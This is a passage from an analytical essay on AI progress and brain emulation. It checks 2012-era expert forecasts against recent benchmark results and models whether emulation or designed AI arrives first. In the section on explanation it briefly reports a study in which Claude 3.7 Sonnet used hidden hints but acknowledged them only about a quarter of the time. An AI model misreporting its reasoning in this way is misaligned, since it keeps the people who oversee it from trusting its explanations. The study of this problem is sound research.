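In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. If the order begins m, q, a, t, for example, then changing mqa to mqt means replacing the last letter with the next one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99 percent of the ordinary problems and 97 percent of a harder set in which the steps skip a letter. People averaged 51.5 percent on the harder set in an earlier study. The weakest model, GLM-5.3, scored 29.5 percent. The researchers used only one scrambled alphabet and did not test people alongside the models, but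 the gap between GPT-5.4 and the human average is very large.

ARC, a family of puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, tests abstraction more broadly. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, the second version, rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. The human score on this version is often given as 100 percent, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that this means at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the typical person's score should be listed as about 53 percent.

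The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that people could solve every game while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With its hidden reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent in November, also with a special set-up.

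To examine how models get their answers, Mitchell and her co-authors asked people and models for both an answer and the rule behind it in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They used ConceptARC, which has 480 easier puzzles about ideas such as "inside" and "above". OpenAI's o3 solved 77 percent when it received the grids as numbers, and people solved 73 percent. But in a version of the test where o3 could also run code, about 27 percent of its correct answers came with a wrong rule or one the designers had not intended, compared with about 7 percent for people.

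One puzzle, for instance, required the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The comparison with people is imperfect, because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People also worked from pictures, which do not show the colour numbers.

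When o3 had to work from pictures too, it solved only 6 percent of the puzzles, or 29 percent when it could use code to help read the image. It often found the intended rule but failed to draw the result. So in 2025 people were far ahead at seeing the puzzle and somewhat ahead at finding the rule that would carry over to other puzzles.

Newer tests leave some doubt about how well models generalise. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, found in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026) that children and adults easily carried analogies into unfamiliar domains but the language models they tested did not. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63 percent of the grids right but solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.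 However, they tested only downloadable models, which are weaker than the leading ones. They also found that puzzles involving the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar activity inside the models even when the rules were otherwise quite different, which suggests that the models do form some general concepts.

Analogical reasoning in AI has come much further than 8.5 percent of the way to human level. Whether it has reached that level depends on how much weight we give to flexible transfer. The evidence that people are better at flexible transfer comes mostly from weaker or older models.

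### Describing a short video, in 2012 and now

The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was the system in *Video In Sentences Out* (Barbu, Bridge and colleagues, 2012), which combined many separate parts. Detectors searched each frame for 25 kinds of object, and a tracker linked the detections into paths. Another part classified body postures. A statistical model for each type of action then compared these movements with patterns learned from 3,480 training videos, and the system assembled a sentence from a vocabulary of 118 words, including 48 verbs.

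The researchers tested the system on 749 clips, which averaged about 14.5 seconds. It wrote three sentences for each clip, and human judges decided whether each sentence was true and whether it described an important event. Of the 2,247 sentences, 601 (26.7 percent) were true and 178 (7.9 percent) described an important event. *Video In Sentences Out* reports that the system produced at least one true sentence for only 49.4 percent of the clips.

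Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, ran a comparable test at the data company Deccan AI. Six models described 196 clips with a median length of 10 seconds, writing a paragraph for each, typically of 64 to 95 words, without a fixed vocabulary. Trained reviewers rejected any paragraph with a material error. They accepted 752 of 1,144 paragraphs as written, or 66 percent, and the best model scored 72.7 percent on the clips that all six had completed.

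| | 2012 system | Six models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clip | 14.5 seconds (mean) | 10 seconds (median) |
| Output judged | One sentence | A whole paragraph |
| Words available | 118 | Unrestricted |
| Judged true or acceptable | 26.7% | 66% |
| Important event | Described in 7.9% | Marked as missing in 11.5% |

The bottom two rows understate the improvement, because a paragraph has more chances to go wrong than a sentence. If each paragraph has five sentences, 93 percent of all sentences would be acceptable if every rejected paragraph contained only one bad sentence, and 66 percent if every sentence in the rejected paragraphs were bad. The true figure is probably nearer 93 percent, since about a third of the rejections led to changes of fewer than six words.

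The models still make mistakes that a careful person would not. One described a single person's two hands as two people working together. Models also confuse a moving camera with moving objects. When reviewers checked the models' more detailed descriptions, a few seconds of video at a time, they found factual errors in 34 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for the paragraphs. When they had accepted the paragraph, they still rejected some part of the detailed description 35 percent of the time.

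*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) found that video descriptions by online workers were also "generally unreliable". In *VideoA11y* (2025), viewers compared descriptions of 47 longer videos by trained people with those by a system built on GPT-4V, a model from 2023. They gave the system higher average ratings for accuracy, clarity and two other qualities, but only the difference in clarity was statistically significant. Machines have thus gone from describing videos wrongly most of the time to roughly matching an ordinary human describer, though careful reviewers can still improve on about a third of the machines' descriptions.

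### Language, knowledge and teaching

Researchers in 1993 saw natural language processing as a set of tasks such as analysing grammar, translating, extracting facts and answering questions. Language models now do all of these, usually without a separate program for each. None of the error types named in the video test concerned grammar, because the models' English was no longer the problem. In 2014 Peter Norvig told Hanson that deeper question answering still had a long way to go. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, subject experts score about 65 to 70 percent, and by late 2025 the best models scored above 90 percent.

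People probably still do better than AI in languages with little written text and at noticing what a speaker leaves unsaid, but these are exceptions. By Cardie's estimate, the field should have been only about a third of the way to human ability, and by Kautz's, only 15 percent.

Knowledge representation is harder to judge because the verdict depends on what the field was aiming for. In 1992 it meant finding ways to write down facts and rules so that a machine could reason with them, and the best-known project, Cyc, employed people to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models answer most common-sense questions without a hand-built database. The field is close to its aim if that was a machine that could use everyday knowledge, but training mostly bypassed the problem of building a store of knowledge that people could inspect and correct.

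Some recent models do write their knowledge down, though. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each unfamiliar game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions it planned to take. The 17 million lines of formal logic in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are another example. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for symbolic models of this kind for years, calls the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Shanahan's 10 percent may have been fair in 2012, but 17 percent is very hard to defend now.

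Among the fields that machines have since entered successfully, Wendy Hall's answer about computer-assisted training implied the most distant date. In a Harvard trial in 2023, physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. In a 2025 trial in British secondary schools, pupils tutored by a Google model, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending, did at least as well as pupils with human tutors. But design matters a great deal. In a Turkish school, pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam than those who practised without one.

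None of these trials tested whether an AI tutor can keep a reluctant pupil working for a whole year, which is a large part of a teacher's job. Even so, the results are better than a field less than 1.7 percent of the way to human ability should produce.

### Where people are still well ahead

The robotics answers have held up better. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, competitors wrote programs to control a simulated robot in fifty household tasks, many involving several rooms and dozens of steps. The winning program scored 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. People had completed the same tasks by steering the simulated robot remotely to provide training examples, so the low score was due to the programs, not the robot's body.

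The remaining tasks may be much harder, so a score of 26 percent does not mean that robots have covered 26 percent of the distance to human ability. The score also comes from a simulation, where contact between objects is simpler than in a real kitchen. But no program in 2014 could have attempted most of these tasks, so Aaron Dollar's rate, which implies about half a percentage point of progress since then, looks too slow. Jeff Legault's date of 2396 also seems far too late, although robots are still so far behind that the evidence can't rule it out.

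Thore Husfeldt's field is explanation. In 1997 an expert system could explain an answer by listing the hand-written rules it had applied. The list was accurate, but few outsiders could follow it. Language models now write clear explanations that may leave out what actually produced the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into exam questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so only about a quarter of the time.

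Beger and colleagues had a better result, with models' stated rules for the grid puzzles matching their answers in over 90 percent of the cases checked. But a model could produce a matching rule without having used it to reach the answer. People also misreport their own reasons, so human level may be a lower standard here than it sounds. Husfeldt's estimate that the field had covered less than 0.5 percent of the distance was probably too pessimistic, but he was right to think a convincing explanation would be hard to get.

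### Why the straight line failed

One possibility is that the experts badly misjudged past progress. Suppose machines reached human level at analogies in 2026, 34 years after the starting point for Mitchell's estimate. If progress was linear, the field had covered 20/34 of the distance, or 59 percent, by 2012. Mitchell's estimate of 5 percent would then be too low by a factor of twelve. The same calculation for language gives 61 percent by 2013, so Cardie's estimate would be too low by a factor of three.

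Analogical reasoning was probably no more than halfway to human ability in 2012. The best video system Hanson saw that year wrote false sentences nearly three quarters of the time, and Mitchell's low opinion of neural networks in 2021 suggests that the kind of ability she cared about had changed little by then. The experts' percentages were vague, but they were probably not far off as descriptions of what programs could do at the time.

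The pace of progress must have changed after Mitchell gave her answer, because neither a straight line nor a steady exponential curve connects that answer to the present. For a field to go from 5 percent to 100 percent in fourteen years, its rate of progress would have to double about every three and a quarter years. If it had been doubling that quickly since 1992, 89 percent of the progress between 1992 and 2012 would have come in the second decade. Mitchell would surely have noticed that, and she reported no acceleration.

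The best explanation for the change is that one general method overtook many fields at once. The 2012 video system combined work from several specialities, including object detection, tracking and sentence generation. One trained network now does all of this and much else. Khedia and colleagues' video tests and Long and colleagues' letter puzzles had two models in common. One of them, Kimi K3, solved 85 to 91 percent of the puzzles and wrote acceptable descriptions for 71.5 percent of the clips. OpenAI likewise presents GPT-6 Astra as a single model that leads in software engineering, science, computer use and professional work.

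A field-by-field poll could not have revealed this. Each expert reported how far her field had come with its own techniques, and Hanson had no reason to ask about a technique that would come from outside the field. When AI Impacts extrapolated the answers, it noted this weakness and warned that some subfields important to general AI might not exist yet. No one in the poll represented the field of training enormous networks on text.

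The larger 2016 survey contains weak evidence of the same thing. Respondents' descriptions of progress in machine learning as a whole implied human-level ability 32 years from 2020, while descriptions of progress in narrower subfields implied 44 years. AI Impacts found this surprising, because a machine learning system that matched people at everything would also match them in each subfield. One possible explanation is that people who followed the general method saw faster improvement than people who followed a particular task.

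But a single general method has not overtaken every field equally. Language models had a vast supply of text to learn from, and programs that solve puzzles or prove theorems can often check their own answers. Robots have no comparable record of what hands feel and do, and a failed attempt in a real kitchen takes time and can break things. Explanation lags because it is much easier to reward a model for a right answer than for an accurate account of how it got there. Hanson was therefore right to look at fields separately, though he was wrong to assume that each would keep its old pace.

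Hanson could reply that passing tests is different from matching people across a field, and ARC Prize itself says that its games have fixed rules and do not represent the complexity of the real world. This is a good reason not to treat a score of 100 percent as proof that analogical reasoning is solved. It is a much weaker defense of a forecast of 8.5 percent, especially since video description, question answering and teaching have also improved.

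The answers about constraint satisfaction have held up best, along with those that reported a recent acceleration, which the straight-line extrapolation ignored. The low estimates for robotics and explanation are still believable as accounts of how little those fields had achieved, though the dates they imply are not. The forecasts for language, teaching and analogy have failed. Analogy matters most for Hanson's conclusion, because Mitchell's answer about it matches the poll's median date of 2392.

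## Whether a predictable project arrives first

Even if emulation supporters are right that copying a brain needs only engineering while designed AI still lacks an idea, emulation may not come first. The engineering may take a very long time even if people can schedule it, and the missing idea may come next year even though nobody can schedule it. To say which comes first, we have to compare how long each will take, and we can't learn that from calling one an engineering problem and the other an insight problem.

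### A fixed date against a random one

A simple model shows how the comparison works. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a forecast. Emulation takes exactly T years. Designed AI needs one more idea, which is as likely to occur to somebody in one year as in any other, with an average wait of M years. Once somebody has the idea, AI follows immediately. The chance that nobody has had it after t years is e^(−t/M), so the chance that designed AI comes first is

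P = 1 − e^(−T/M).

If both routes take the same time on average (T = M), designed AI comes first 63 percent of the time. Most waits for a random event are shorter than the average, because a few very long ones pull the average up. Half end within 0.69 M, so emulation is more likely to come first only if T is less than about 0.69 M. For a 50-year emulation project, the average wait for the idea would have to be more than 72 years.

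The last column of the table is for the case where AI needs five ideas, one after another, with the same average total wait. AI then comes first if at least five ideas arrive within T years. The average number arriving in that time is 5T/M.

| Emulation takes (T) | Average wait for AI (M) | AI first, one idea | AI first, five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 100 years | 39% | 11% |
| 50 years | 50 years | 63% | 56% |
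| 50 years | 25 years | 86% | 97% |

With five ideas, whichever route is clearly shorter on average becomes more likely to arrive first, as in Hanson's argument about lumpiness. This greatly improves emulation's chances in the first row, but only because AI has become more predictable there. In the last row, it improves AI's chances.

Making emulation less predictable would improve its chances in this model. If emulation also depended on a single random idea, with an average wait of T, designed AI would come first with probability T/(T + M). When the averages are equal, that is 50 percent, down from 63 percent when emulation has a fixed date. In a race against something random, the chance of finishing early raises the odds of winning more than the matching risk of finishing late lowers them. A fixed date is still useful to a funder who has to plan.

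Nobody knows M, the average wait for the missing idea. If it is equally likely to be 25, 100 or 400 years, AI's chances of arriving before a 50-year emulation project are 86, 39 and 12 percent, which average 46 percent. Putting the average of the three values, 175 years, into the formula would give only 25 percent. So not knowing when the missing idea will come is not a reason to expect it late. Even the distant date from Hanson's poll, 2392, read as an average wait of 380 years, would give a single random idea a 23 percent chance of beating an emulation due in a century.

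To conclude that emulation will come first because it needs no insight, supporters also have to argue that the average wait for AI is long. This requires them to forecast when an insight will come, but their case starts from the claim that such forecasts are impossible.

The model leaves out the time developers would need to build an AI after having the idea. Including it would improve emulation's chances. If building took ten years and both averages were 50 years, AI's chance of arriving first would fall from 63 to 55 percent. The model also assumes that ideas arrive at a constant rate, but more researchers, more computing power and AI systems that produce ideas would all raise that rate. Finally, it treats the two routes as independent, but AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to be useful in AI. An emulation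 project might supply AI's missing idea before the emulation was finished.

A steady project has one advantage. In the model, each year of work brings an emulation a year closer, while the expected wait for an idea stays the same however long people have already waited. If each takes 50 years on average and the idea has not come after 30, AI's chance of finishing first is down to 33 percent. This holds only if the emulation project keeps to its schedule.

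### When the computers would be ready

The dates in the 2008 roadmap are mostly estimates of when enough computing power will be available. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when a given budget would buy the operations per second that each level of detail requires. They used two past trends. Supercomputer power had grown tenfold about every four years, while the power of ordinary computers had taken 6.4 years to grow as much. The table gives their dates for the three levels of detail that most workshop participants thought would be enough. The dates for a $1 billion budget follow from their rule for adjusting the other dates.

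| Level of detail | With $1 million | With $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| 5: currents and ion channels | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| 6: also small molecules | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if modelling the brain's electrophysiology (level 5) is enough, and that emulation of simple mammals should be possible one or two decades sooner. If computing hardware improves at the slower projected rate, emulating a human brain by mid-century would require a billion-dollar budget.

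The faster of the two trends has failed. It implied that $1 billion would buy enough computing for level 5 by about 2022, when the fastest machine in the world was some 10,000 times too slow. The slower trend was still roughly right after fourteen years. It implied that $1 billion would buy enough for level 4 in 2023, and the first supercomputer to reach that speed, in 2022, cost several hundred million dollars. Armstrong and Sotala had this kind of success in mind when they said that people forecast grind quite well.

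Computers are a poor test of whether emulation itself is predictable, though, because people build them for other reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom say that the technologies specific to emulation are the hardest to forecast, since few researchers work on them and there is little outside demand. These include handling large amounts of tissue, scanning large volumes, and automatically identifying cell types, synapses and their properties, which together make up most of the steps in turning a brain into a model. Cheaper computing, the part of the project they could forecast best, also helps designed AI.

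In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom also expected that a lack of computing power and of money for large scanning facilities would be most likely to hold back large-scale simulation. Researchers may yet run into those limits with bigger brains. But the worm emulation stalled even though it needed neither great computing power nor large scanning facilities.

### Sandberg's simulated futures

Six years later, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate when emulation itself would arrive. The model drew random values for each uncertain quantity, calculated an arrival date, and repeated this for 100,000 scenarios to see how the dates spread. In each scenario, emulation arrived when the last of three things was ready: computers, scanning, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

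For the computers, he sampled the level of detail required, centred on detailed models of the cells' electrical behaviour, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He took the future price of computing from curves fitted to historical data. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin at some point in the next thirty years and typically take about ten more. He thought scanning was "basically engineering" and compared it to the Human Genome Project. He assumed that the neuroscience would start at the same time, but gave it a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years compared with 10 for scanning.

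The median arrival date was 2064. Half of the successful runs fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4 percent fell before 2040. Sandberg also tried two other ways of projecting the price of computing.

| Projection of computing power | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs in which computers never suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, newer data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Levels off, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
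| Grows exponentially for ever | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The medians cover only the runs in which an emulation arrives. Across all runs, the chance of an emulation is 40 percent by 2064 in the main version and about 25 percent by 2059 with the older data.

The exponential curve assumes endless growth, yet it gives the latest date. Sandberg explains that it follows the slower long-run trend, while the other curves pick up the faster growth after 2000. Computing was supposed to be the easy part to extrapolate, but these two defensible choices put the median half a century apart.

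Sandberg calls neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on funding, on whether researchers happen to choose methods that suit the brain, and on luck and skill. He thinks forecasters probably can't use their normal method of looking at how long similar projects took. Nobody will know which projects are similar until researchers have learned a lot about the problem, and by then the comparison will come "too late to be useful". If neuroscience is the last part to be ready, he says, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period in which outsiders saw no progress.

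This is very close to the usual description of an insight problem, and it comes from one of the people who did most to argue that emulation is engineering. Neuroscience arrived last in 35 percent of the runs in the main version and in 51 percent with the older data, and in those runs T is not a fixed number.

Sandberg says that the results mostly combine his own guesses, and that he assumed the problem of interpreting scans can be solved. The model is useful for showing how much the date depends on each guess, but its median of 2064 deserves little weight.

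### Ten years to a human brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a biologically accurate software model of the brain. In 2006 he said the project was "probably going to outlive all of us", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. But in July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, and that a hologram would then give a talk there.

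Exactly ten years after the promise, The Atlantic's *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reported that there was still no simulated human brain. By then Markram had founded the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 for a grant of up to €1 billion, and had again said that a cell-by-cell simulation would take a decade. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. It had involved about 500 scientists and received €607 million.

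It did produce other things. Its scientists mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions, and a French trial with 356 patients is testing whether computer models of individual brains can help surgeons treat epilepsy. Outside reviewers found that the project had significantly advanced neuroscience, according to the *Independent expert report* from EBRAINS, the data platform that grew out of it. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as a reference model of a whole mouse brain, along with tools for building more. That is a much smaller goal than modeling a human brain, and a reference model doesn't copy any particular mouse's brain.

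Supporters of emulation can fairly say that this was not their forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom never promised a human brain by 2019, and Markram was building a model of a generic brain from many sources rather than scanning a particular one. Many neuroscientists had thought his goal far-fetched from the start, and in 2014 almost 800 of them signed an open letter calling the project badly conceived. Markram blamed his slow progress on non-scientific "political resistance". Quarrels over money and management did take up much of the project's early years, so its failure is not a clean test of the science.

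But a forecast for a large project also has to allow for quarrels. Armstrong and Sotala praised project managers' estimates only when the managers were not directly involved, and Markram was raising money for his own project. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the project might not have got funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If funders reward early dates, the dates the public hears will tend to be too early, even for ordinary engineering.

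The Atlantic article also reports an objection from the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay that matters more for emulation in general. Markram wanted a simulation in which researchers could test ideas about the brain, but Lindsay said they would need very advanced ideas about the brain to build it. She was talking about a model assembled from general knowledge of brains, whereas a scan of one brain would supply much of the missing detail, though not the rules its parts follow.

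### Forecasts that are still open

The next deadline is from Eon Systems, which wants to build a full digital emulation of a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a report in The Verge. A faithful emulation by then is very unlikely. Eon has not yet faithfully emulated even a fly, and the NIH plans to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by that date. Schons thinks reliable recording of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, "if at all".

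Eon Systems might still announce a mouse brain emulation. Gizmodo describes the same target as simulating a mouse's entire connectome, which is a looser goal than emulating its brain. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is. Until the company publishes that framework, it will be hard to say whether it has met its deadline.

More cautious forecasters give dates too distant to check. Hanson expects emulation within roughly a century. Randal Koene, chairman of the Carboncopies Foundation, told Tech Brew (2019) that he would be "astonished" by even a simple upload of a mouse within 20 years, and "equally astonished" if nobody emulated a human brain within a century. In 2025, a neuroscientist quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* said he would be shocked if mind uploading worked within 100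 years, though it might in 200. He and Koene disagree widely about the timing of a project whose main attraction is supposed to be its predictable schedule.

Forecasts about brain research can also be too pessimistic, as the Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse map seems to have been. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, reviews a 2014 book of forecasts by neuroscientists and concludes that people are very bad at predicting exponential technologies. He also finds that naming a useful capability often led somebody to achieve it, even when the first proposed method failed. This gives supporters some reason to think that people will eventually find a way to do each step of an emulation, but it doesn't show when they will.

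In the illustrative model, the odds depend heavily on the unknown date when emulation will arrive. Sandberg's median estimate is 38 years from 2026. If that is right, emulation is more likely to arrive first if the average wait for a single missing AI idea is more than 55 years. If emulation takes a century, the average wait has to be more than 144 years, and if it takes two centuries, almost 290.

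## What emulation proponents say after deep learning

Emulation has a good chance of arriving first only if designed AI is still decades away, and the success of deep learning has made such a long timeline much harder to believe. Hanson has said more about this than any other supporter of the reply. He still supports the reply, but in a weaker form.

### Hanson since the poll

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gave his book an 80 percent chance of being a useful guide to the future and offered to bet on it at even odds. In the book, he had put the chance at 5 percent or more, or at least 30 percent if his main assumptions held. He gives Windows 10 as an example of current software, so he must have written the post between 2016, when the book came out, and late 2021, before ChatGPT.

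The 80 percent refers to Hanson's claim that emulations would earn a substantial share of world income for a time after they became as cheap as an ordinary worker, not to the chance that emulation comes first. He didn't specify the share, but thought his scenario would still be "pretty relevant" if it were 10 percent. Even if computers had already taken most mental work from people by then, Hanson expected emulations to take many of those jobs back, because they would run on the same fast-improving hardware as other software.

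Hanson says that a new technology usually displaces old ones completely when it comes from one or a few key innovations and has a simple common core. Asphalt and air-conditioning took over almost completely, but steel never fully displaced wood. He expected AI to be a large and varied collection of tools, which would leave emulations plenty to do. He also expected brain software to be "a marvel of integration and abstraction". Programmers, by contrast, build artificial software from modules that exchange information only in specified ways, which makes it quicker to write but also quicker to become obsolete. He concluded that matching brains at what they do best with such software would take unrealistically large investments for a long time.

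Deep learning fits this argument badly. Developers train a language model as a single network, and nobody specifies in advance what information its parts can exchange. One general method has also overtaken many of the polled subfields at once, which by Hanson's rule makes AI look more like asphalt than steel.

Hanson compared the two routes directly a little later, when the magazine Return asked him when computers would be smarter than people. He mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as the demonstrations then in the news, which puts his answer between 2021 and early 2023. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. In his book, designed AI is less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrive, so this was a large retreat from that position. The comparison leaves out every other kind of designed AI, so he may have given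 emulation less than even odds overall. But he was still "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and he again offered to bet.

Hanson pointed out that human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI, whose share of income had risen very slowly. He did not mention his poll. On the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a speaker said that Hanson likes to extrapolate this trend, which gives an answer of centuries, but argued that it can't tell us when full automation will come. The criticism comes from people who also expect a long wait. A small share can be a poor guide to timing. If AI earned 0.1 percent of world income and its share doubled every year, it would pass half in nine years.

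The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Is AGI Far?*, an interview with Hanson from 27 February 2024, covers "a several century innovation pause" and the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. Hanson worries that falling birth rates could cause the pause. He explains in Nothing Human's *robin hanson on cultural evolution* that in standard models of economic growth, innovation "grinds to a halt" if population declines. AI would then have to arrive either before the decline or after it ended. Sixty to ninety years from 2024 is 2084 to 2114, somewhat before his median date of 2150, but this is a window of opportunity rather than a new forecast. A pause would delay emulation too, because it would need engineers even if it were purely an engineering problem.

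Hanson is still publicly associated with emulation as an adviser to Eon. In an interview available by August 2026, he told Info-Tech Research Group that we should think of AI as our descendants, and that the greater danger is humanity losing its ability to evolve culturally.

He does not appear to have publicly changed his mind about the basic claim that human-level AI is far off and that emulation could well come first, but he has changed how far ahead he puts emulation. Bergal (2019) reported from an AI Impacts interview that he thought human-level AI was a century away, perhaps several. He also said in the interview that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The transformer looks like such an example if Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right about how much it helped.

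### Whether it matters that language models fall short

One defense of the reply is that language models, however impressive, still lack general human ability. Hanson discussed a version of this in a 2024 interview, that chess and routine benchmarks poorly predict how AI will perform in the economy. There is still good evidence for it. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the presenter Rob Wiblin cites, among other evidence, AI's trouble with running a business, and finds that models struggle with complex real-world tasks. Household robots are also well behind people.

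But lists of what AI can't do have gone out of date quickly. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September 2026 that the Singularity had started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. If he is right, AI still has real gaps, but they no longer suggest that human-level AI is centuries away.

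Even if language models do stop short of human ability, emulation would not be the only alternative. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, argues that human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is different from language models and more powerful. Developers who worked out this algorithm could program it and train it from scratch, without scanning anyone, and the result would be designed AI. So Byrnes can agree with Hanson that language models lack something important and still give emulation no advantage. To argue from the failings of language models that emulation has an advantage, supporters would have to show that every other kind of designed AI will also be slow to develop.

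### A slower path that people can plan

Other supporters have largely stopped predicting that AI will arrive late. In May 2023, Sandberg and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, gathered about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire to review the subject. *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that earlier discussions had assumed emulation was a long way off and the timing of AI was very uncertain. Many people had since come to expect AI sooner, and the question was now whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation. In his talk, Sandberg asked whether the two technologies were a match made in heaven, a race between tortoise and hare, or a case of "Too Little, Too Late".

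This version of the reply keeps the contrast between engineering and insight but drops the claim about which approach will win. Its best example is a plan by David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who told the workshop how people might upload a human brain before 2040 with unlimited funding. He discussed the plan later that year with Sandberg, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart and others on the forum LessWrong, in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023).

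Dalrymple begins with an argument about which details matter. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can drift no further than across the tiny gap at a synapse, so all other fast signals must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across cell membranes. Everything that matters for thought must therefore happen at membranes and synapses, and a modeller can ignore the rest of the cell. Like Hanson in his decoupling argument, Dalrymple argues for scale separation, but Dalrymple also specifies where the boundary lies.

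It has two weaknesses. First, some signals that bypass synapses in the worm act in less than a second, although they travel very short distances. Second, a reader objected that most of what we care about takes minutes of thought, not a quick reaction, and may depend on changes in the synapses themselves. The organiser of the discussion recalled Dalrymple saying that an upload might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories.

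Even if the argument holds, a scan has to show the many kinds of protein that control a membrane's electrical behaviour, as well as shape. Dalrymple bets that at least dozens of these proteins differ in ways that matter. He wants to enlarge the tissue 11 times in each direction and label them with glowing tags. A human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres would swell to about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the scan would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds. X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, would be much faster, but they can distinguish very few tags.

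| | Light-sheet microscopes | Synchrotron X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Machines needed to finish in ten years | 600,000 | 300 |
| Price of each | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Cost of machines | $120 billion | $3 billion |
| Can it map many kinds of protein? | If the labelling works | No |

The cheap option also assumes a tenfold improvement in speed, and it would be enough only if researchers could infer the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses. To find out whether they can, they would first have to label the proteins in samples from every brain area. Dalrymple put the chance that membrane proteins will be a blocker at about 70 percent, and the chance that glia, the brain's main cells besides neurons, will be one at about 30 percent.

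He would work out how to turn a scan into a running model using organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from human cells. Researchers can record activity throughout a living organoid, then slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduces that activity. This is a sensible way to get many paired datasets quickly. But an organoid has no behavior, so nobody can check whether the copy remembers or behaves as it should.

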